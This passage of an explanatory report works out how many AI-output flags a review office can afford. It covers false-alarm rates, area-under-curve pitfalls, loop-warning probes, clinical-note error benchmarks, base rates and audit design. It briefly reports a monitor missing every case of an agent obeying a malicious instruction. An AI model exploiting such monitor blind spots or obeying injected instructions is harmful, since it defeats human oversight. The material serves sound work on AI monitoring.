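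A flag budget per task has to be calibrated on whole tasks, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks. Suppose a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per check and checks an agent ten times during a task. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 checks, it is about 64%. The real figures may be lower because checks of the same task are usually related.

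### Why a high area under the curve can mislead

One of Gao's monitors had an area under the curve of 0.92 for single attempts. With the cut-off for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the malicious instruction. With the cut-off for a 10% budget, it detected four.

A monitor can have a high area under the curve and still find no errors on a small flag budget, because the area averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, and a small budget allows only the lowest of those rates. For example, suppose that 8% of correct outputs score higher than every error, and that every error scores higher than the other 92%. The area under the curve is then 0.92. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor finds no errors, because it flags only the highest-scoring correct outputs. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it finds every error. The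 area is the same in both cases, so a buyer can't tell from it alone which result to expect.

Choosing a monitor by its area can favour the worse one. In a separate test of monitors that predicted whether a model would refuse a request, Gao trained one version for low false-alarm rates. Its area fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory and used data Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt at a 5% budget made detection worse. The sepsis simulation described earlier showed a similar reversal between two models.

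### Detecting a failure and warning before it starts

A reviewer who checks finished outputs can receive the flag any time before the output goes out. If an agent is about to delete files or send money, the flag has to come before the action. The area under the curve and the detection rate don't measure whether a flag arrives in time.

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained probes to warn of loops in three open language models. In a loop, a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit, so the failure has a clear starting point. They set a false-alarm budget of 5% of healthy responses. On similar test prompts, the probes in the table flagged 5.2% to 5.6% of healthy responses, close to the budget. Between about 3% and 9% of the test responses contained a loop.

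| Model | Loops that set off an alarm | First alarm before the loop | Same for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The three probes seem equally good at detecting loops, but the Mistral probe is of little use as an early warning because three-quarters of its first alarms come after the loop has started. De Negri and colleagues also tested a rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches the length limit. The rule had an area under the curve of at least 0.998 for all three models because every loop reaches that limit, but its alarm always comes too late to prevent the loop.

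On new kinds of prompt, the Llama and Mistral probes still detected almost every loop, with false-alarm rates below 1%. But they gave advance warning for only 20% and 12% of the loops they detected, respectively.

Huang and colleagues' agent monitors show a similar gap. On command-line tasks, the monitor trained to warn within three steps of failure raised an alarm before the final step in 96% of failed runs, with an average of 22% of the run remaining. On web-browsing tasks, it did so in 51% of failed runs, with an average of only 3.5% remaining (counting missed failures as zero), which is less than one step in a typical nine-step run. A reviewer would barely have time to open the flag, so such a monitor would have to pause the agent automatically until someone had checked the flag.

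### Clinical notes and their corrected twins

Hospitals might use language models to find errors in clinical notes, such as a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms. Researchers usually build tests for this by inserting an error into a correct note, so each faulty note is paired with a correct one that differs by one sentence. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) used such pairs to test 15 open-weight models on notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each model judged one note at a time.

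A model passed a pair only if it flagged the faulty note and cleared the correct one. Tossing a coin for each note would pass 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that, and the best, Qwen 3-32B, passed 28%. The worst, Gemma 3-4B, passed under 5%, because it flagged 94% of the faulty notes but also 93% of the correct ones. On the main English test, 10 of the 15 models flagged at least 60% of the notes.

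A model can score below 25% without its flags being worse than random, because these models often gave both notes the same verdict, which always fails, while a coin gives them different verdicts half the time. The test also penalises monitors that flag few notes. A monitor that flagged 20% of faulty notes and 0.5% of correct ones would pass at most 20% of pairs, yet at a 5% base rate its precision would be 68%. The models' main weakness was that they flagged faulty notes only slightly more often than correct ones.

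Their flag rates were also unstable. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones, so a hospital could not safely use results in one language to plan reviewer hours for another. Telling the models to answer "no error" when in doubt changed which mistakes they made, but at least 13 of the 15 still averaged below 25%.

Many of these models had respectable F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and sensitivity S:

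F1 = 2 × P × S / (P + S)

On a test where half the notes are faulty, a monitor that flags every note has a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. A monitor that flags 60% of faulty notes and 20% of correct ones has a precision of 75%, and its F1 is also 0.67. Only the second monitor gives reviewers useful information. The two can score the same because F1 ignores the correct notes that a monitor leaves unflagged, and because flagging everything on a balanced test still gives 50% precision. At a 5% base rate, flagging everything would have an F1 of only 0.10, against 0.22 for the second monitor.

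On the main English test, the three models with the highest F1 scores passed the fewest pairs. They flagged about 95% of all notes, yet a hospital that chose by F1 would have picked them. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, still lists F1 as the measure for detecting errors in MEDEC, the collection that the main English test comes from.

Larger commercial models do better. Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini on the main English test, and it passed 42% of pairs, compared with 24% for the best open model. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) reports the accuracy of larger models on MEDEC. With a standard prompt, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 66% to 67% of notes correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55%. GPT-5 reached 79% after software rewrote the prompt through repeated trials.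 Two doctors scored 80% and 72% on the same collection.

All of these commercial models date from 2025. None of the studies here tested the frontier models of late 2026 on clinical notes, either in pairs or at a fixed flag rate. The weak results for small open models therefore provide little evidence about what the best current models could do, and a hospital considering one would have to run the test itself.

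### Precision when errors are rare

Benchmarks often contain far more errors than real work does, because researchers need enough errors to measure sensitivity. Precision rises with the base rate, so it looks better on such a benchmark than it will in use. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds of a flag being right = odds of the base rate × sensitivity / false-alarm rate

If half the outputs are wrong, the odds that an output is wrong are 1. At a base rate of 5%, those odds are 1/19, so the odds that a flag is right are 19 times lower. Precision of 95% on a balanced benchmark therefore falls to 50% at this base rate, and precision of 75% falls to 14%.

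In Wang's results for Qwen3-8B, the probe caught 27% of the wrong answers at the 10% budget. With 301 wrong answers in every 1,000, that is about 81 true flags and 19 false ones. The 19 false flags fall on 699 correct answers, so the false-alarm rate is 2.7%. In the running example, with 50 wrong outputs and 950 correct ones, the same cut-off would produce 13.5 true flags and 25.5 false ones, and precision would fall from 81% to 35%. The table repeats the calculation for the other two budgets.

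| Budget in the test | Precision, 30% wrong | Marginal precision, 30% wrong | Flags per 1,000 outputs, 5% wrong | Precision, 5% wrong | Marginal precision, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 81% | 39 | 35% | 35% |
| 20% | 68% | 54% | 110 | 20% | 13% |
| 30% | 58% | 39% | 199 | 15% | 7% |

The benchmark would lead an organisation to choose too loose a cut-off. If a step needs a marginal precision of at least 10% to be worthwhile, all three steps look well worth taking when 30% of answers are wrong. When only 5% are wrong, the last step has a marginal precision of 7% and isn't worthwhile. Only the first setting fits within the running example's limit of 48 reviews a day. It would find 13.5 errors a day, compared with 22.5 for the imaginary strict monitor.

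The drop is larger for clinical notes. GPT-5 mini's reported scores imply that it flagged about 60% of faulty notes and 23% of correct ones. Because 52% of the notes in the test were faulty, its precision was about 74%. If only 5% of notes were faulty, it would raise about 250 flags per 1,000 notes, and only 12% of them would be right. Reviewing those flags at 5 minutes each would take more than 20 hours.

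These calculations assume that sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same when errors become rarer, but either may change. An AI system that makes fewer mistakes has probably stopped making the obvious ones, and those that remain may be harder to catch. Errors that researchers insert into a correct note may also differ from those that doctors or AI systems make. Advani's detector is easier to judge on these points because the agents made the mistakes themselves and the base rate was already 7%. An organisation that recalculates a benchmark's precision for its own base rate should still check the result on a random sample of its own outputs.

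## A flag budget worked out step by step

So far, the running example has used an assumed base rate, threshold and set of cut-offs. A real office would have to measure or agree on these figures, and some would stay uncertain. The six steps below work through the example to reach a decision.

### Step 1: estimate the base rate

The office draws a random sample of outputs and has people check each one carefully, whatever score the monitor gave it. If 20 of 400 sampled outputs are wrong, the estimated base rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3% to 7.6%. At 5 minutes each, the checks take 33 hours, which is more than eight days of the office's entire review time.

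| Base rate | Flags per day, strict setting | Marginal precision, strict to middle | Marginal precision, middle to loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 34 | 15% | 6% |
| 5% | 41.5 | 21% | 9.5% |
| 7.6% | 53 | 29% | 14% |

With a 10% threshold, moving from the strict setting to the middle one is worthwhile anywhere in this interval if the office has enough reviewers. Moving from middle to loose may or may not be. At the top of the interval, even the strict setting produces more than the 48 flags that reviewers can open.

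The audit has to be more thorough than an ordinary review, or it will miss the same errors. US states audit food benefits this way. Each month they draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files and interview the recipients again. They count a payment as wrong only if it is off by more than a set amount, which was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year. An office likewise needs a written definition of an error before it starts its audit.

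The sample should also cover the same outputs the monitor will check. Chohlas-Wood calculated error rates from a public version of the food-benefit audits that leaves out households found to be ineligible. In 52 of 53 jurisdictions, the calculated rate was lower than the official rate.

The choice of reference answers can also change the budget. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tests a model that turns police crash narratives into data and calculates what share of the model's positive findings people must review for 90% of the findings to be right. For all nine variables compared, that share was smaller when the reference was human readings than when it was the coded fields of the crash records.

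### Step 2: agree on the threshold

The review and repair times in the example give a threshold of 10%. As a check, a manager asks the reviewers how many doubtful flags they would open to find one error. Answers between eight and twelve would mean thresholds between 12.5% and 8.3%. The rate for the loose setting's extra flags, 9.5%, is within that range, so the reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether those flags are worth opening.

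When an office can't agree on how much harm an error does, Lijo suggests calculating the level of harm at which the decision would change. In one of Lijo's examples, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. The tool is worth using only if an error does less harm than the loss of 600 minutes.

The same method works for cut-offs. Going from the strict cut-off to the middle one takes 180 more minutes of review a day and finds 7.5 more errors, or 24 minutes per extra error. Going from the middle cut-off to the loose one takes another 525 minutes and finds 10 more errors, or 52.5 minutes per extra error. The office only has to decide whether catching an error is worth less than 24 minutes of review, more than 52.5 minutes, or something in between.

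### Step 3: find the cut-off

The office next needs to find the score at which marginal precision falls to 10%. The random audit of 400 outputs is too small for this, because only about 14 of them would score between the strict and middle cut-offs. The office would do better to sort past outputs into bands by score and check 100 from each band near the likely cut-off.

If 21 of 100 outputs between the strict and middle settings are wrong, the confidence interval runs from 14% to 30%, safely above the threshold. The next band averages 9.5%, which is too close to the threshold to judge. The office therefore provisionally chooses the middle setting. A slightly looser cut-off might be better, since the higher-scoring outputs in the next band are probably wrong more often than the rest.

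The office should test its chosen cut-off on outputs it did not use to choose it, because the best of many cut-offs may have done well by luck. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, a review budget intended to give 90% precision gave 90.6% on held-out data, but the lower confidence bound was 84.4%.

### Step 4: apply the capacity limit

The middle setting produces 77.5 flags a day, but the reviewers can open only 48. Hiring more reviewers would be worthwhile if they corrected every error they opened, but suppose the office can't afford to this year. It then uses the strict setting, which produces an average of 41.5 flags a day and avoids the overflow that would leave good flags unopened.

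The limit of 48 comes from dividing hours by minutes, and it assumes that reviewers work equally well all day. US rules for laboratories that read cervical smears, published in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), set limits more carefully. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and a full 100 must be spread over at least 8 hours. Laboratories may not use this maximum as a performance target. Supervisors set a limit for each person, based partly on rechecking 10% of the cases that person called negative, and reassess it at least every six months. An office could similarly use its reviewers' measured accuracy to set their daily limits.

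### Step 5: allow for a falling response rate

Many calculations stop at step 4. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for example, links the cut-off, the scores and the review budget, but assumes reviewers are always right. In practice, reviewers may correct a smaller share of the flagged errors when they see more flags or when a larger share of the flags are false.

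The number of errors corrected is the number of true flags multiplied by the response rate. Write r for the response rate at each setting. The middle setting corrects more errors than the strict one only if:

30 × r(middle) > 22.5 × r(strict), or r(middle) / r(strict) > 22.5 / 30 = 0.75

This is the break-even response ratio. The middle setting's response rate can be up to a quarter lower than the strict one's before the office loses corrections by loosening the monitor. The ratio for going from middle to loose is also 0.75 (30 / 40). Each ratio depends only on the sensitivities of the two settings, so it doesn't change with the base rate.

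The response rates in the next table are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works. Another assumption is that the office has hired enough reviewers to spend 5 minutes on every flag.

| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags per day | 22.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Assumed response rate | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Errors corrected per day | 20.3 | 21 | 16 |
| Repair time prevented | 16.9 hours | 17.5 hours | 13.3 hours |
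| Review time | 3.5 hours | 6.5 hours | 15.2 hours |
| Net time saved | 13.4 hours | 11.0 hours | −1.9 hours |

The middle setting's response rate is 78% of the strict one's, just above break-even, so it corrects slightly more errors. But it takes 3 more hours of review to prevent less than 40 minutes of repairs. The ratio of 0.75 is therefore only a minimum. To pay for the extra review time as well, the middle setting needs:

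r(middle) ≥ 0.75 × r(strict) + 0.1 × 36 / 30

The last term is the threshold multiplied by the 36 extra flags and divided by the middle setting's 30 true flags. If the strict setting's response rate is 90%, the middle setting's has to be at least 79.5%, a ratio of 0.88. If reviewers missed errors because they skipped flags at random, and so spent no time on those flags, the strict setting would still save more time, 13.8 hours against 13.0.

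The assumed fall in response may be too steep. The signal-detection model described earlier gives response ratios of about 0.9 from strict to middle and 0.8 from middle to loose, both above break-even. But the fall could also be steeper than assumed. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who faced thousands of alerts a day, gave up on them and went back to inspecting the data by hand.

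Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance dropped 30% for each extra reminder per patient encounter. An office can use this figure only as a stress test, because it isn't a causal estimate and a queue of flags has no obvious equivalent to a reminder per encounter.

For the stress test, suppose the response rate starts at 90% and falls by 30% with each loosening of the monitor. Corrections drop from 20.3 to 18.9 and then to 17.6, so the strict setting is best. But the study's confidence interval extends to a fall of only 18%, and at that rate corrections rise from 20.3 to 22.1 and then to 24.2. Loosening the monitor could plausibly raise or lower the number of corrections, so the office needs its own measurements before it pays for more review.

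### Step 6: compare with simple alternatives

Reviewers who opened 41.5 outputs a day at random would find about 2 errors, against 22.5 with the strict setting. A monitor should at least beat the random rate, but a weak one can do that and still save no time. At twice the random rate, the low end for Song and colleagues' peer-review monitor, reviewers would find about 4 errors and prevent about as much repair work as the reviews took. At three times the random rate, the high end, they would find about 6 errors and save a net 1 hour and 44 minutes a day.

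The monitor saves less time if users would have caught some of the errors unaided. If they would notice a third of all errors, as supposed earlier, the strict setting with a 90% response rate adds 13.5 corrections a day rather than 20.3, and the net saving falls from 13.4 hours a day to 7.8. The saving would disappear if users caught about 80% of errors unaided.

The office in the example should choose the strict setting and cap flags at 48 a day. Given the assumed response rates, it should do this even if it gets money for more reviewers.

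The calculation also gives the conditions that a useful monitor must meet:

- Precision × response rate × the share of errors that nobody else would catch is greater than the threshold. For the strict setting, this is 0.54 × 0.9 × 0.67, or about 33%. For the loose setting it is only about 6%.
- The last flags added pass the same test on their own.
- Reviewers have time to open the flags, including on busy days, and open them before the error does harm.
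- The monitor finds more errors than the same number of reviews chosen by a cheap rule, such as reading the longest outputs first.
- The figures come from the office's own outputs and are recent.

### When the AI system improves

Suppose a new version of the AI system makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs instead of 50, and the monitor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same.

| At a 1% base rate | Strict | Middle | Loose |
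|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per day | 24.3 | 55.5 | 156.5 |
| True flags per day | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Precision | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| Marginal precision | 19% | 4.8% | 2.0% |

Errors have fallen by 80%, but the strict setting's flags have fallen by only 41%, because false alarms on correct outputs did not fall with the errors and now make up most of its flags. The middle setting's overall precision is 11%, just above the 10% threshold, but only 4.8% of the flags it adds to the strict setting's catch real errors.

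An office that kept filling all 48 reviews would open about 24 flags from that band each day. Reviewing them would take nearly 2 hours and prevent less than 1 hour of repairs. The office should cut its budget to the 24 or so flags that the strict setting produces, with some room for busy days. Even those flags are now barely worth opening. With a 90% response rate and users who notice a third of errors, the first condition in the list gives 11%.

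The office can work out in advance when to change settings. With a 10% threshold, enough reviewers and a full response, the best choices are:

| Base rate | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Switch the monitor off |
| 0.5% to 2.2% | Strict |
| 2.2% to 5.3% | Middle |
| 5.3% to 32% | Loose |
| Above 32% | Review everything |

A stricter cut-off than any of the three might still be useful below 0.5%, but it may have to be much stricter. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a large organisation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. If a second monitor screened those alerts with the strict setting's rates, about one flag in 445 would be right. To reach a precision of 10% with the same sensitivity, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.04% instead of 2%.

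### Why some reviews should go to unflagged outputs

When true flags become rarer, the AI system may have improved or the monitor may have stopped detecting its errors. Reviewers can't tell which from the flags alone. Similarly, when alerts in the public-health project were uninteresting, reviewers couldn't tell a calm day from a badly chosen threshold. Random checks of unflagged outputs can show whether the monitor is missing errors.

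If every output in a random sample is correct, the office can put an upper limit on the share of unflagged outputs that are wrong. The calculation is the one used earlier for calibration sets. For a limit of 1% with 95% confidence:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 299

The number of clean audits needed is about 3 divided by the limit on the error rate, so a 1% limit takes about 300. If one audit finds an error, the office needs about 475 audits in total for the same limit. If auditors catch only 80% of the errors in the cases they review, 300 clean audits support a limit of about 1.25%.

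In the running example, a sample with no errors is unlikely, since 2.9% of the outputs that the strict setting leaves unflagged are wrong. An audit of 300 would find about nine errors, with a confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.6%, or 15 to 54 missed errors a day. Combined with the 22.5 true flags, that range would put the monitor's sensitivity between about 30% and 60%, which is a rough estimate, but sensitivity can't be estimated from the flags alone.

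Whether to aim for a 1% limit depends on its purpose. Twenty-nine clean audits are enough to show that unflagged outputs fall below a 10% threshold for routine review. The 1% limit is for an office that has to tell its users how many errors still reach them.

The strict setting leaves an average of 6.5 reviews a day unused, so 300 audits of random unflagged outputs would take about nine weeks. Reviewers would find about 0.2 errors a day in these audits, compared with about 1.4 if they spent the same time on the next most suspicious outputs, so auditing would mean correcting just over one fewer error a day. Second checks of dismissed flags would also take up most of this spare time, so an office that wants both audits and second checks may have to alternate between them.

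Laboratories that read cervical smears have to check far more. Federal rules require them to review, before reporting results, at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative. The selection must include both random cases and cases from patients with a higher than average risk. In the running example, 10% of unflagged outputs would be 96 a day, twice what the reviewers can handle.

Lawyers use a similar audit, called an elusion test, when software or keywords have sorted a large collection of documents. They review a random sample of the documents set aside as irrelevant. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a US case in which the court found such a test reasonable and proportional. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only this set can overstate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends also sampling the documents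 reviewers have already judged.

The warning applies strongly to monitors with a low response rate. With the loose setting and a 40% response rate, reviewers correct 16 errors, wrongly dismiss 24 and never see 10. An office that audited only unflagged outputs would miss the 24 dismissed errors and conclude that it corrects 62% of errors (16 of 26), when it actually corrects 32% (16 of 50).

### Testing the flag rate locally

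In a silent trial, the monitor scores live outputs but reviewers don't see its flags. The office can count flags on ordinary and busy days, check a sample against the correct answers and repeat steps 1, 3 and 4 with real data.

Such a trial can reveal faults that don't show up in tests on stored data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for a blockage. The area under the curve was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 in the first silent trial, where the chosen cut-off flagged all 523 kidneys. Much of the problem came from a change in the image file format. After the team fixed this and retrained the model, the area rose to 0.91 in a second trial. Even then, the model flagged 46% of kidneys without a blockage, a rate the clinic could not have worked out from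 the area alone.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 such trials and found no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported measures such as precision and the area under the curve, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was true in the clinic. A silent trial can't measure the response rate, because nobody responds to hidden flags.

To measure that, the office has to change the flag rate and watch what reviewers do. The simplest way is to start with the strict setting, loosen the cut-off slightly each month, and stop when corrections no longer rise enough to justify the extra reviews. But if the AI system or the workload changes in the same month, the office may credit the wrong cause.

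A randomized change avoids this. Suppose four reviewers each work an hour a day. Two, chosen at random, start with the strict setting and the other two with the middle one, and they swap after four weeks. Mixing the two settings in one reviewer's queue would not work, because the extra flags could affect how that person treats the rest. The pair with the middle setting needs about 1 hour and 14 minutes more each day, or a lack of time will lower its response rate.

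Over eight weeks, the strict setting would produce about 450 true flags and the middle setting about 600. If their response rates were 90% and 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the middle rate to the strict rate would run from about 0.73 to 0.83, before allowing for differences between reviewers. The office couldn't be sure that the middle setting corrects more errors, because the interval includes 0.75, the ratio at which both settings correct the same number. It could conclude that the extra corrections don't justify the extra review time, because that would require a ratio of 0.88, which is above the interval.

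Getting that precision would take about 130 hours, because someone would have to check every dismissed flag to find out which were true. Checking a sample, or planting known errors, would take less time but give a wider interval. Four weeks may also be too short for fatigue to build up, since responses to the clinical-trial alerts described earlier declined over 36 weeks.

Hospitals have shown that repeated short trials are practical. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes trials at NYU Langone Health that randomized patients or whole practices to different versions of an alert for four to six weeks at a time. The researchers chose safety measures before each change and tracked clicks almost in real time. Three rounds of new wording and images for a tobacco alert made no significant difference. New wording for a flu-vaccine alert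 barely changed how often it fired, which stayed at about 23 times per patient per day.

Flu alert firings then fell to 7.3 after the team removed a button that dismissed the alert only briefly, let nurses silence it for longer, and switched it off in unsuitable units. Vaccination compliance stayed between 88% and 91%. The team did not randomize these later changes, so other differences between the periods may have contributed to the drop. The problem in the tobacco trial was that acceptance already ranged from 21% to 26% between the groups of practices before anything changed. An office with few reviewers should record each person's response rate before its trial starts.

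A trial can also measure what people catch unaided. In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, the software generated and logged alerts for clinicians in the control group but didn't show them. An office that doesn't want to hide its best flags could keep showing all the strict ones and randomly show or hide those between the strict and middle cut-offs, which nobody sees now. Later checks of both groups would show how many errors users found themselves when the flags were hidden.

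If even that is too much work, the office can compare outputs just above its current cut-off with those just below it. The two groups have nearly the same chance of error, but reviewers see flags only for the first. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of flags near the cut-off, which are the ones the office would gain or lose by moving it slightly. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running prediction models inside live medical records, suggests this approach for alerts that appear only above a risk threshold.

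Before each of these trials, the office should write down which results would make it return to the old setting. In the example, it could return to the strict setting if the middle setting's response rate fell below three-quarters of the strict setting's, or if the audits showed more errors reaching users.
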